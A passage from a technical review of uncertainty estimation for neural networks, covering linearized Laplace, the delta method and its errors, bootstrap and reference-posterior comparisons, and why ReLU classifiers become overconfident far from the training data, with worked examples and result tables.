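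*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) uses a second-order expansion for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a product of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix. The paper keeps the shift in the average but drops the extra variance because it is proportional to the square of the weights' variance. This approximation works well only while the weights' variance is small.

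### A product of two weights

As an example, the network f = w₂w₁x has trained weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, each with an independent error of standard deviation s. The gradient with respect to the weights is (0.5x, x), so the linear variance is 1.25s²x². The only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, which equals x and adds s⁴x² to the variance. There are no higher-order terms, so the total variance is exactly 1.25s²x² + s⁴x².

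| Standard deviation of each weight | Linear error bar | True error bar | True divided by linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.112x | 0.112x | 1.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.559x | 0.612x | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.12x | 1.50x | 1.34 |
| 2 | 2.24x | 4.58x | 2.05 |

For standard deviations of s, the ratio of the correct value to the linear estimate is √(1 + 0.8s²). This ratio is the same at every x because x cancels. The linear estimate is 9% too small when s = 0.5 and too small by a factor of 2.05 when s = 2.

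An unfamiliar input can still have a larger error than a familiar one if the output there depends on weights that the training data barely constrain. Suppose the network has a second input and a second pair of weights, so that f = w₂w₁x₁ + v₂v₁x₂, and x₂ is always zero in the training data. The weights w₁ and w₂ each have a standard deviation of 0.1. Training stops early and leaves the second pair at its starting values, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 2. In the table, x₁ stays at 1 while x₂ increases.

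| x₂ | Linear error bar | True error bar | True divided by linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 1.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 4.58 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 224 | 458 | 2.05 |

Most of the increase in relative error occurs between x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 0.1, where weights that the training data barely constrain come to dominate the output. Increasing x₂ another thousandfold adds almost nothing to the relative error.

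If a penalty on large weights had instead driven the second pair to zero, its gradient would also be zero. The linear error bar would then stay at 0.11 for every x₂, although the true error bar at x₂ = 1 would be 4.

### Comparing outputs along draws

The check that takes the least compute is to draw weight vectors from the Gaussian, run the network once with each, and subtract from each output the linear prediction f(x; ŵ) + g(x)'δ for the same draw.

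In the two-weight example with s = 0.5, the root-mean-square gap is 0.25x, or 45% of the linear error bar. The true error bar is only 10% larger than the linear one, because the gap is uncorrelated with the linear part and √(1 + 0.45²) = 1.10. Measuring the gaps estimates this difference more precisely than comparing the two standard deviations. With 100 draws, the standard deviation of the actual outputs has a sampling error of about 10%, as large as the difference, while the gaps determine the correction to within about 3%.

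The size of the gap between the network and its linear approximation does not show whether the linearized prediction or its error bar is right. If only the last layer's weights are uncertain, the gap in the logit is zero at every input, even far from the training data, because the logit is linear in those weights. The error bar can still be wrong. The gap can also be large when the linearized prediction is good. On MNIST, Roy and colleagues found an accuracy of 93% for linearized Laplace and 15% for sampled Laplace, so the gaps must have been enormous. The sampled predictions were poor because the Gaussian extended along straight lines, while the equivalent weight vectors form curves. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) uses differential geometry to correct this misalignment.

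The user can test the Gaussian with the same draws by weighting each one by the ratio of its posterior density to its density under the Gaussian. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of these weights, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of draws if all the weights are equal and is close to 1 if a single draw has nearly all the weight. In a test on a small network, *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) used 1,000 draws, and the effective sample size approached 1,000 as the data became more informative.

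For large networks, this test would reject a Gaussian that is good enough for most purposes. If the Gaussian is 10% too wide in every direction, the effective share of the draws is 98% with one weight, 22% with 100 weights and about one in four million with 1,000 weights.

### Shrinking the draws

If the second-order term accounts for the gap, halving δ should divide the gap by four. This always happens in the two-weight example, but not always in the earlier example sin(wx), with x = 1,000, w = 1 and an error bar of 0.01 on w. The table starts with a change in w of one error bar.

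| Change in w, in error bars | Gap between linear and actual output | Previous gap divided by this one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.45 | |
| 1/2 | 3.94 | 1.9 |
| 1/4 | 2.56 | 1.5 |
| 1/8 | 0.74 | 3.5 |
| 1/16 | 0.18 | 4.1 |

The second-order expansion describes this function only for changes of about an eighth of an error bar or less. Adding the term ½tr(HSHS) to the variance would not fix the estimate, because higher-order terms also matter for changes of a full error bar.

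The test is also good for finding programming errors. If the gap only halves each time, even for tiny draws, the gradient is probably wrong, perhaps because the code computed it with dropout (randomly disabled units) on. The gap can also shrink this slowly if the input is exactly at the point where a ReLU unit switches.

Every smooth function passes this test if the draws are small enough. Passing with small draws therefore confirms that the gradient is correct, but not that the linear approximation holds across the whole Gaussian.

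### The implicit delta method

*The Implicit Delta Method* (Kallus and McInerney, 2022) obtains the variance by refitting the model instead of computing S. The method adds λ times the output of interest to the log-likelihood that training maximizes, continues training until the model converges again, and divides the resulting change in the output by λ.

The added term pushes the weights in the direction λg(x), and the curvature of the objective limits how far they move. To first order, the weights move by λSg, where S is the inverse of that curvature, and the output moves by λg'Sg. Dividing the output change by λ gives the delta method's variance. This ratio provably converges to the correct large-sample variance even if λ stays fixed as the data grow.

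On four classification datasets, the method was 18 to 29 times faster than a bootstrap with 50 refits. For MNIST, it took 303 seconds instead of 7,164. In a simple regression task, values of λ below 0.01 gave poor results, probably because of numerical errors, while λ = 0.512 was more accurate than the ordinary delta method. However, each output needs its own refit, which is practical for one average over a dataset but requires a lot of computation for error bars on 10,000 separate images, even if each refit takes only a few steps.

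With a very small λ, the method reproduces the delta method, so agreement between the two gives no information about the error of the expansion. A larger λ can reveal nonlinearity, especially when refitting with both λ and −λ. If the log-posterior were quadratic and the output linear, the two refits would change the output by equal and opposite amounts.

One example is the last section's network, a × ReLU(bx₁ + x₂), trained only on the input (1, 0). At the unfamiliar input (0, 1), it outputs a. The table gives the error bar by several methods. Each refit includes the penalty on the weights.

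| Method | Error bar at (0, 1) |
|---|---|
| Linearized Laplace with the Gauss-Newton matrix | 0.71 |
| Implicit delta method, λ close to 0 | 0.50 |
| Implicit delta method, λ = 1 | 0.62 |
| Implicit delta method, λ = −1 | 0.43 |
| Integration over the posterior | 0.48 |

The refits raise the output from 1 to 1.38 but lower it only to 0.82, which correctly indicates that the posterior has a longer tail above 1 than below. They also give a better error bar near λ = 0, because they use the exact curvature instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix. The residual is only 0.01 per example, but over 100 examples the term that the Gauss-Newton matrix omits doubles the precision in the unconstrained direction, from 1 to 2.

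At the familiar input (1, 0), the method gives an error bar of 0.10 for any moderate λ, the same as linearized Laplace. The method runs the original network but doesn't underfit, because every refit still has to match the data.

Kallus and McInerney warn that the method is unreliable if training has not converged and can mislead with small datasets. If training stopped early, part of the change after refitting comes from the extra training. Refitting with λ = 0 would measure that part. A refit also stays near one solution, so it misses disagreement with other solutions that fit the data equally well.

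### Refitting on resampled data

The bootstrap uses neither the linear expansion nor the Gaussian approximation. Nilsen and colleagues ran it once with all 100 networks starting from the same random weights and once with each starting from different ones. Different starting weights gave wider error bars, presumably because training reached different minima. They also applied the delta method to 16 networks that differed only in their starting weights. On CIFAR-10, its agreement with the bootstrap varied considerably between networks. They concluded that the delta method misses the variance between minima.

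With 50 networks, a bootstrap error bar has a sampling error of about 10%. That is precise enough to detect the factor of 2.05 in the two-weight example, but not the 9% difference.

The bootstrap is least informative about weights that the data do not constrain. In the example with two pairs of weights, x₂ would be zero in every resampled dataset. If all the networks started from the same weights, the second pair would contribute no spread. If they started from different weights, its spread would depend on the programmer's choice of initialization, which may not represent anyone's beliefs about the weights.

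### Comparisons with a reference posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can compute a nearly exact posterior for small networks. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) compares this method with two linear estimates. The first is the squared length of the gradient, which is equivalent to using the identity matrix for S. The paper developed this estimate for language models, whose training data are usually unavailable. The second is a Laplace estimate, which computes S from the curvature.

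The table shows how the variance from each estimate correlates with the reference variance. The Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only their rank order. In the XOR problem, diagonally opposite quadrants belong to the same class.

| Problem | Gradient length, Pearson | Gradient length, Spearman | Laplace, Pearson | Laplace, Spearman |
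|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, straight boundary | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Two classes, XOR | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes, rings | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Several classes, clusters | 0.86 | 0.97 | not reported | not reported |
| Several classes, spirals | 0.76 | 0.91 | not reported | not reported |
| Several classes, rings | 0.88 | 0.97 | not reported | not reported |
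| Regression, linear | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Regression, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The nonlinear regression network had 97 weights, and the eigenvalues of its curvature matrix ranged from 1 to 14,648. The identity covariance does not account for these differences, and replacing it with the Laplace covariance raised the Pearson correlation from 0.73 to 0.93. Since both estimates use the same expansion, Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that the identity covariance was the main source of error.

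The same reasoning gives a different answer for the binary classifiers. On XOR, the Laplace covariance raised the correlation only from 0.65 to 0.68, so most of the disagreement must have another source. One possible source is the linear expansion, because these estimates linearize the probability instead of the logit. Another is the Gaussian approximation to the posterior. When the researchers averaged p(1 − p) over the Laplace posterior, the result correlated with the reference at only 0.08 on XOR and 0.19 on the rings, compared with 0.76 and 0.95 when they used the trained weights alone. They take this as a sign that the Laplace posterior is a poor approximation for these networks.

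Correlation does not measure whether the error bars are the right size. In the two-weight example with standard deviations of 2, the linear and true variances have a correlation of 1 across values of x, even though every linear error bar is less than half as wide as it should be.

The researchers also varied the size of a network that separates two rings. The table shows four of the nine sizes they tested, with the gradient's squared length as the estimate.

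| Weights | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 1,284 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 17,412 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 1,065,012 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The correlations dip at intermediate network sizes and then partly recover. The proposed explanation is that a tiny network's posterior is about equally wide in all directions, while a very large network's posterior is set mostly by the prior. At intermediate sizes, the data constrain some directions much more than others, so the identity matrix is a poor approximation of the posterior covariance. The study did not repeat the test with a Laplace covariance, so the dip may be weak evidence about the accuracy of the linear expansion.

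A second test used networks with up to about 100 million weights and mean-field variational inference as the reference. The Pearson correlation was again lowest when the number of weights was close to the number of training examples, but the Spearman correlation stayed above 0.96. This reference is much weaker because it fits an independent Gaussian to each weight around a single solution, so it can't reveal errors from correlated weights or from other solutions.

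Even an exact posterior is a limited reference because it depends on the assumed prior and model, so it would not have revealed the bias of the straight line at x = 100. A sampler can also fail to reach distant sets of plausible weights, and this becomes more likely as the network gets larger.

### Separating the expansion from the Gaussian

Comparing three predictions at the same input separates the two errors: the linearized network's prediction, the original network's prediction under the same Gaussian, and the reference posterior's prediction. The first two differ because of the linear expansion, and the last two differ because of the Gaussian approximation. The next table shows this comparison for three examples, the first two from the previous section. For the pair of loose weights, the prior has mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, and there are no relevant data.

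| Example | Linearized | Original network, same Gaussian | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| a × ReLU(bx₁ + x₂) at the familiar input (1, 0) | 1.00 ± 0.10 | 0.57 ± 0.57 | 1.00 ± 0.10 |
| The same network at the unfamiliar input (0, 1) | 1.00 ± 0.71 | 1.00 ± 0.71 | 1.10 ± 0.48 |
| Loose pair v₂v₁x₂ at x₂ = 1 | 0.50 ± 2.24 | 0.50 ± 4.58 | 0.00 ± 4.00 |

In the first example, two large errors cancel. In the second, the expansion is exact and all of the error comes from the Gaussian. In the third, the expansion makes the error bar half as wide as it should be, and the Gaussian is centered in the wrong place because training stopped early. A user who compared only the first two columns would distrust the best estimate in the table and accept one that is almost 50% too wide.

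If a reference posterior takes too much computation, the user can still hold the gradients fixed and change S. Grünefeld and colleagues did this for a classifier of two rings, computing the curvature from only the top or bottom half of its training data. The average uncertainty in the top half of the input space was 0.05 times that in the bottom half when they used the top half of the data, and 19 times when they used the bottom half. With the identity matrix as S, the ratio was 1.06, close to the 1 that the problem's symmetry requires. The expansion was the same each time, so the whole difference came from S.

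### Curvature measures from nonlinear regression

Statisticians have long tried to predict when a linear approximation will fail. *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?* (2026) traces these diagnostics to a measure of nonlinearity that Beale proposed in 1960. In *Relative Curvature Measures of Nonlinearity* (1980), Bates and Watts described the problem geometrically. As the parameters vary, the fitted values at the n training inputs trace out a surface in n-dimensional space. The linear approximation replaces this surface with a flat one on which equal changes in a parameter move the fitted values equal distances.

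Intrinsic curvature is the bending of the surface itself. Parameter-effects curvature comes from the parameter lines drawn on the surface, which may be curved or unevenly spaced. *The geometry of nonlinear least squares* (2010) compares it to the curvature of a coordinate mesh. Choosing other parameters can reduce only the parameter-effects curvature. This is often the larger of the two, and it was larger in all 24 published datasets that Bates and Watts examined.

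The two-weight example is an extreme case because the fitted values are always a multiple of the inputs, so the surface is a straight line with no intrinsic curvature. A user who treated the product w₂w₁ as the single parameter would get an exact linear estimate. *Nonlinear Regression Analysis* (2024) states that standard confidence intervals depend on both kinds of curvature and recommends the profile likelihood when intrinsic curvature is negligible. That method fixes the quantity of interest at a series of values and refits everything else at each one. The implicit delta method follows the same path of refitted models as λ changes, which explains why it worked so well for the product ab.

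Software for small regressions compares the curvatures with a cut-off. R Documentation's *Relative Curvature Measures for Non-Linear Regression* mentions a cut-off of 0.3. For p parameters and n observations, a package by Riazoshams (2014) uses 1/√F, where F is the 95th percentile of the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom. With 2 parameters and 12 observations, this cut-off is 0.49. The formula doesn't apply to a network with more weights than examples, because n − p is negative.

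These measures also describe the surface only at the training inputs. The output at a new input has its own H(x), which can be large even if the training surface is almost flat.

### Wide networks

Very wide networks can become nearly linear in their weights. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explain this through the tangent kernel g(x)'g(z), which is the inner product of the parameter gradients at inputs x and z. The kernel stays constant as the weights change if and only if the network is linear in its weights.

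Their simplest example has m hidden units:

f = (1/√m) Σ vᵢσ(wᵢx)

Each vᵢ is fixed at 1 or −1, and σ is a smooth activation function such as tanh. Each weight wᵢ affects only its own unit, so H is diagonal, with entries vᵢσ''(wᵢx)x²/√m. The largest entry shrinks like 1/√m, while the length of the gradient stays about the same because its m small entries add up. Within any fixed distance of the starting weights, the network therefore approaches a linear function as m grows. The bound on H contains x², so more distant inputs may require a wider network.

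This result covers a fixed distance from the trained weights, but typical draws from a Laplace approximation lie farther from them as the network grows. If all m weights have a standard deviation of s, a typical draw is s√m away. The linear variance is then s²x² times the average of σ'², and the extra variance is ½s⁴x⁴ times the average of σ''². Neither depends on m, so with s = x = 1 and averages of similar size, the extra variance is about half the linear variance at any width. Width alone therefore does not make a local linear confidence estimate accurate if the prior leaves every unconstrained weight with the same wide variance.

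Liu and colleagues also identify two cases in which wide networks don't become linear even within a fixed distance. One is a nonlinear output, such as a sigmoid, which is another reason to linearize the logit instead of the probability. The other is a narrow layer between wide ones, and the two-weight example has only narrow layers.

### Piecewise-linear activations

ReLU and leaky ReLU units are linear until they switch between active and inactive. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (Adams and Venturi, 2026) describes the first-order expansion of a leaky ReLU network as exact for changes in inputs and weights that switch no unit. This is true when only the input or only one layer's weights change. When several layers change together, their weights multiply and the expansion is no longer exact. For the product w₂w₁x, the linear error bar is too small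 by a factor of 2.05, even though no unit switches.

Linear error bars become less accurate as networks get deeper. For a product of ten weights, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the linear error bar is 0.316 and the true one is 0.323. If each standard deviation is 0.5 instead, the linear error bar is 1.58 and the true one is 2.88.

Counting how many units switch for each draw takes almost no extra computation. A hidden unit with input w₁x, where x is positive and w₁ has mean 1, switches in 2% of draws if the standard deviation of w₁ is 0.5, and in 31% if it is 2. Frequent switching is a clear warning that the linear approximation may be inaccurate, but when weights in several layers are uncertain, the approximation can be inaccurate even if few units switch.

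### How many weights a Gaussian can describe

The theory of the Laplace approximation addresses the other source of error, the Gaussian. Researchers measure this error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This distance ranges from 0 to 1.

*Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions* (Katsevich, 2023) shows that for d parameters and n observations, the distance is at most about d/√n times a factor that depends on the model. This bound requires only that n be much larger than d², whereas most earlier results required n to be much larger than d³ (*Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein von Mises Theorem*, 2023). A logistic regression example shows that the d² requirement can't be weakened in general.

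For neural networks, the bound is usually uninformative. The CIFAR-10 network of Nilsen and colleagues had 122,570 weights and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so d/√n is 548, although the distance cannot exceed 1. Reducing d/√n to 0.1 would take about 1.5 trillion images. Even the 4,450 last-layer weights in Malmström and colleagues' experiments give a value of about 20. The Gaussian may still be a good approximation in these cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

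Some papers overlook the number of weights when they discuss the error of the linear approximation. For example, *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) cites an error that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, and argues that the large datasets of deep learning make the approximation even more accurate. But that rate assumes a fixed number of weights, and networks trained on large datasets are usually large too.

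*Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) stresses that the d² requirement depends on the model and cites a case in which the existing proof requires n to be much larger than d³. Katsevich adds that the model-dependent factor can grow with d.

The leading part of the error is easier to compute than the bound. It is one twelfth of the average absolute third derivative of the log-posterior along draws from the Gaussian, so it measures how lopsided the posterior is. In Yee's example of the logit for a group of 100 people, with no prior, the leading error is 0.015 if 75 people have the outcome and 0.13 if 99 do. For a neural network, the calculation could detect a lopsided posterior near the trained weights, but not a second peak elsewhere.

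One error bound that Katsevich reviews replaces the dimension d with an effective dimension that falls as the prior becomes stronger. *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation* (2022) lists deep networks among the models that motivate such bounds. However, the bound Katsevich reviews assumes that the negative log-posterior is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a minimum amount everywhere. A network that multiplies two weights together can violate this assumption, because equally good solutions lie along a curve and the straight line between two of them passes through worse ones.

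## What happens as the input moves ever farther away

Exact results exist for one way of moving away from the training data, which is to multiply an input by an ever larger number. As that number grows, the confidence of an uncorrected ReLU classifier approaches 1. With a local linear confidence estimate, the confidence approaches a lower limit, because the logit's error bar eventually grows in proportion to the logit. That limit can still be very high, and the confidence can rise on the way there.

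### Why an uncorrected ReLU network becomes certain

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU and leaky ReLU networks, including convolutional and residual ones. Here d is the distance an input has moved from the all-zero input in a fixed direction.

For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is an affine function of its input, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region, so a straight path that leaves a region cannot return to it. Since the number of patterns is finite, the path eventually enters a region and stays there.

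In this outermost region, every logit is a linear function of d. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others grows linearly with d, so that class's softmax probability approaches 1 unless another class ties for the largest slope. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical slopes in every direction, so ties occur in only a negligible share of directions.

Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to calibrate a classifier, doesn't stop confidence from approaching 1 as the input moves farther away. Dividing them by 3 only roughly triples the distance at which the network reaches a given confidence.

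Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a similar result for inputs in which only one feature grows. This can happen in tables of measurements, where a laboratory value recorded in the wrong unit may be a thousand times too large.

The theorem does not cover smooth activations such as GELU, a rounded version of ReLU. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens to zero on one side. This is probably because some units in the network flatten on one side and some on the other.

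### Why the corrected confidence levels off

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, worked out what linearization changes for two classes. In the outermost region, the logit is ad + c, where the slope a and the constant c both depend on the weights. Let h be the derivative of a with respect to the weights and k the derivative of c. The parameter gradient is then dh + k, and the delta method gives

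variance of the logit ≈ d²h'Sh + 2d h'Sk + k'Sk

At large distances the first term dominates, so the error bar is close to bd, where b = √(h'Sh) is the error bar of the slope. MacKay's probit formula divides the logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the logit's variance. Both the logit and the divisor grow in proportion to d, so d cancels:

corrected logit → a/(b√(π/8)) ≈ 1.6a/b

The confidence therefore approaches the sigmoid of 1.6|a|/b, which is below 1 whenever the slope is uncertain.

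Suppose the logit is 2d and its error bar is 1.5d. The last column of the table shows the sigmoid averaged over the Gaussian, computed by numerical integration instead of MacKay's formula.

| Distance d | Uncorrected confidence | MacKay's formula | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.811 | 0.810 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.867 | 0.874 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.892 | 0.907 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.894 | 0.909 |

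The correction prevents near-certainty, but the corrected confidence still rises with distance. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that this always happens in the outermost region if the network has no bias terms (the constants added in each layer). They present the result as a guarantee that the confidence there never exceeds the limit it approaches.

With bias terms, the confidence can also fall as d grows. If the logit is 4 + 2d and the error bar is still 1.5d, MacKay's formula gives 0.988 at d = 1 and 0.927 at d = 10, and the confidence again approaches 0.894.

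The limit under integration, 0.909, is the probability that the slope is positive. This is because, very far away, almost every plausible logit is so large in either direction that the sigmoid is close to 0 or 1. With more than two classes, the limit for each class is the probability that it has the largest slope.

### What sets the limit

Kristiadi and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the limit that hold for every direction. If only the last layer's weights ŵ are uncertain, the logit is at most |ŵ| times the length of the feature vector. Its error bar is at least √λ times the same length, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of S. The lengths cancel, which gives

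limiting confidence ≤ sigmoid(1.6|ŵ|/√λ)

For uncertainty in all layers, let u be the vector of the logit's slopes with respect to each input feature in the outermost region, and J the matrix of derivatives of u with respect to the weights. The bound becomes

limiting confidence ≤ sigmoid(1.6|u|/(s√λ))

where s is the smallest singular value of J, the least factor by which J' can stretch a vector.

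These bounds can be extremely loose. If the last layer's weight vector has length 2 and the smallest variance is 0.01, the first bound is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁴. If S has zero variance in some direction, as it does in some low-rank methods, the bounds allow a confidence of exactly 1. The slope's error bar can then be zero for some inputs, and the network's confidence on those inputs goes to 1, as it does without the correction.

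The prior variance, which is the inverse of the prior precision, has a large effect only if the slope depends on weights that the data constrain weakly or not at all. In the example with a slope of 2, suppose the slope's derivative h has length 1.5 and points in a direction that the data don't constrain. The limiting confidence is then 0.999 for a prior variance of 0.1, 0.894 for 1, 0.66 for 10 and 0.55 for 100. But if the data add a precision of 100 in that direction, the limit stays above 0.999999999 however large the prior variance is.

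Kristiadi and colleagues prove that raising the prior variance never raises the classifier's confidence at any input, including inputs near the training data. A variance large enough to remove all overconfidence far from the training data can therefore make the classifier underconfident near it.

The limit can also depend on which of several equivalent weight vectors training returns. Suppose the outer slope is the product of a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights, both equal to √2. The data constrain neither weight, so each keeps the prior's error bar of 0.75. The slope is then 2, its error bar is 1.5, and the limiting confidence is again 0.894. Doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the function unchanged, but with the same prior the limit drops to 0.81. If the factor is ten instead of two, the limit drops to 0.57.

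*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* shows that choosing the prior precision by MacKay's evidence method doesn't remove this dependence, because the chosen value changes too. The paper instead balances each unit's incoming and outgoing weights in a standard way before fitting the Gaussian, so that all equivalent weight vectors give the same variance at every input.

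### The limit for the original network

*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* warns that linearized Laplace can behave like a sophisticated linear model far from the data. But a ReLU network is also linear in the input there, so it is more useful to compare the distributions of its slope in that region.

The argument for the integrated limit above also applies to the original network with any distribution over its weights. Each plausible weight vector eventually gives a probability near 0 or 1, so the average approaches the probability that the outer slope is positive. Any weight vector with a slope of exactly zero, perhaps because all the relevant units are inactive, contributes a constant probability instead. Linearization replaces the true distribution of the slope with a Gaussian.

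The two limits agree if the slope is nearly linear in the weights over their plausible range and the posterior is close to Gaussian. The table shows two cases in which they differ.

| Example | Linearized | Original network, same Gaussian | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, ten examples of one class | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.99995 |
| Product of two loose weights | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

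In the first example, the logit is wx, the prior variance of w is 25, and all ten training examples are at x = 1 and belong to class 1. The most probable w is 4.1, with an error bar of 2.2. The symmetric Gaussian approximation gives a 3.3% probability that w is negative, whereas the exact posterior gives 0.005% because the data make negative values very unlikely. Far from the data, the exact calculation is therefore more confident than the approximation. A Gaussian always leaves some probability for a slope of the opposite sign, so the approximation's limiting confidence can be below 1 merely because of the Gaussian's shape.

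The second example treats the output of the loose pair from the previous section, v₂v₁x₂, as a logit. With no relevant data, the exact posterior gives positive and negative slopes equal probability. The linearized confidence has a higher limit than the exact confidence because its Gaussian is centered on the arbitrary values of v₁ and v₂ at which training stopped.

Ulmer and Cinà prove that several uncertainty scores computed from multiple ReLU networks, including the variance between the networks and the entropy of their average prediction, level off in the same way. With two classes, the confidence of an ensemble of five networks will usually approach 1 if all five agree, 0.8 if four agree, and 0.6 if three agree.

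They conclude that such methods cannot reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs. The theorem alone does not imply this, because an uncertainty score can level off far above its usual value on the training data.

### Tests on scaled noise

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the theory on images of random noise with pixel values multiplied by a large factor. The next table shows the results for a factor of 2,000. The AUROC measures how well low confidence separates the noise from ordinary test images. The KFAC version covers all layers but uses sampled rather than linearized Laplace.

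| Training data | Measure | Trained weights only | Last-layer Laplace | KFAC, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Confidence on noise | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.556 |
| MNIST | AUROC | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence on noise | 0.987 | 0.174 | 0.618 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.109 | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| SVHN | Confidence on noise | 0.987 | 0.275 | 0.624 |
| SVHN | AUROC | 0.119 | 0.996 | 0.940 |
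| CIFAR-100 | Confidence on noise | 0.995 | 0.059 | 0.371 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 0.028 | 0.999 | 0.842 |

Last-layer Laplace detects the noise almost perfectly on three of the datasets and fails completely on MNIST. The paper describes all the Bayesian methods as performing well in this test, which is not true of last-layer Laplace on MNIST. The failure doesn't contradict the theory, since a limit below 1 can still be as high as 0.999.

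The test also favors the method, because the researchers chose a prior variance that gave both low confidence on unscaled noise and good predictions on ordinary images.

In a separate test with two classes and a factor of 100, last-layer Laplace lowered the confidence on noise from nearly 1 to between 0.51 and 0.68. It also lowered the average confidence on ordinary images of two hard-to-distinguish digits, from 0.999 to 0.794.

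The improvements were much smaller on unscaled images from other datasets, such as house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network. Across eight such comparisons, last-layer Laplace raised the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.028 compared with using the trained weights alone.

### Making the variance grow faster

Confidence falls to chance only if the error bar grows faster than the logit. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) achieve this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* by adding infinitely many imaginary ReLU units to a trained network.

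With a single input x, each imaginary unit outputs zero up to some point c and x − c beyond it. The points are evenly spaced from zero outward, and each unit has an independent random output weight with mean zero. A unit adds variance in proportion to (x − c)². As the spacing shrinks and the variance of each weight shrinks with it, the sum becomes an integral:

added variance = σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3

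where σ² sets the overall scale. With a finite number of units, every unit would eventually be active, and the variance would grow only like x². Infinitely many units ensure that new ones keep becoming active. A mirrored set covers negative x, and the method averages the added variance over the input features.

The added variance is zero at the origin, so it barely changes predictions for familiar inputs when the training data is centered there. It doesn't change the average logit at all.

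Far from the training data, the logit grows like the distance d and its error bar like d^1.5, so the corrected logit shrinks like 1/√d. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that with C classes, every class probability approaches 1/C. In the running example, an added variance of d³ gives a confidence of 0.79 at d = 1, 0.71 at d = 10, 0.58 at d = 100 and 0.53 at d = 1,000.

The imaginary units represent possible bends in the true function beyond the data, which a single straight line cannot capture. But the data contain no evidence about these bends, so the low confidence at distant inputs comes from an assumption. Whether distance alone should make a classifier uncertain depends on the task.

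In tests on scaled images from the four datasets, the extended networks reached chance-level confidence at fairly small scale factors. Ordinary last-layer Laplace never quite reached it, and the gap was largest on MNIST.

At moderate distances, adding imaginary units only at the input has little effect because x³ is tiny near the origin. The researchers therefore also added them to the hidden layers, where an out-of-distribution image may be farther from the training data. The next table shows how many out-of-distribution images were mistaken for ordinary ones when the detection threshold accepted 95% of ordinary images, averaged over five out-of-distribution image sets.

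| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights only | 28.2% | 38.9% | 17.8% | 72.2% |
| Ensemble | 23.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% | 74.7% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| Extension, tuned on ordinary images | 3.9% | 29.6% | 13.8% | 65.8% |
| Extension, tuned on noise as well | 3.6% | 24.2% | 9.6% | 63.0% |

The extension helps greatly on MNIST but only modestly elsewhere. Tuning σ² on noise improved detection but slightly worsened calibration on ordinary images. Calibration worsened more when the researchers replaced the noise with photographs closer to the training data, because one scale factor per layer cannot give unfamiliar images a high variance while giving a low variance to ordinary images that resemble them.

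The theorem doesn't explain these improvements, which come from the extra variance in the hidden layers at moderate distances.

### Images and moderate shift

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1 and an image therefore cannot move arbitrarily far from the origin. They still found the same kind of overconfidence at modest scale factors. When they multiplied noise images by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, the median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then clipped the scaled images back to the valid range, and at least 98.7% of them still received a confidence above 95%.

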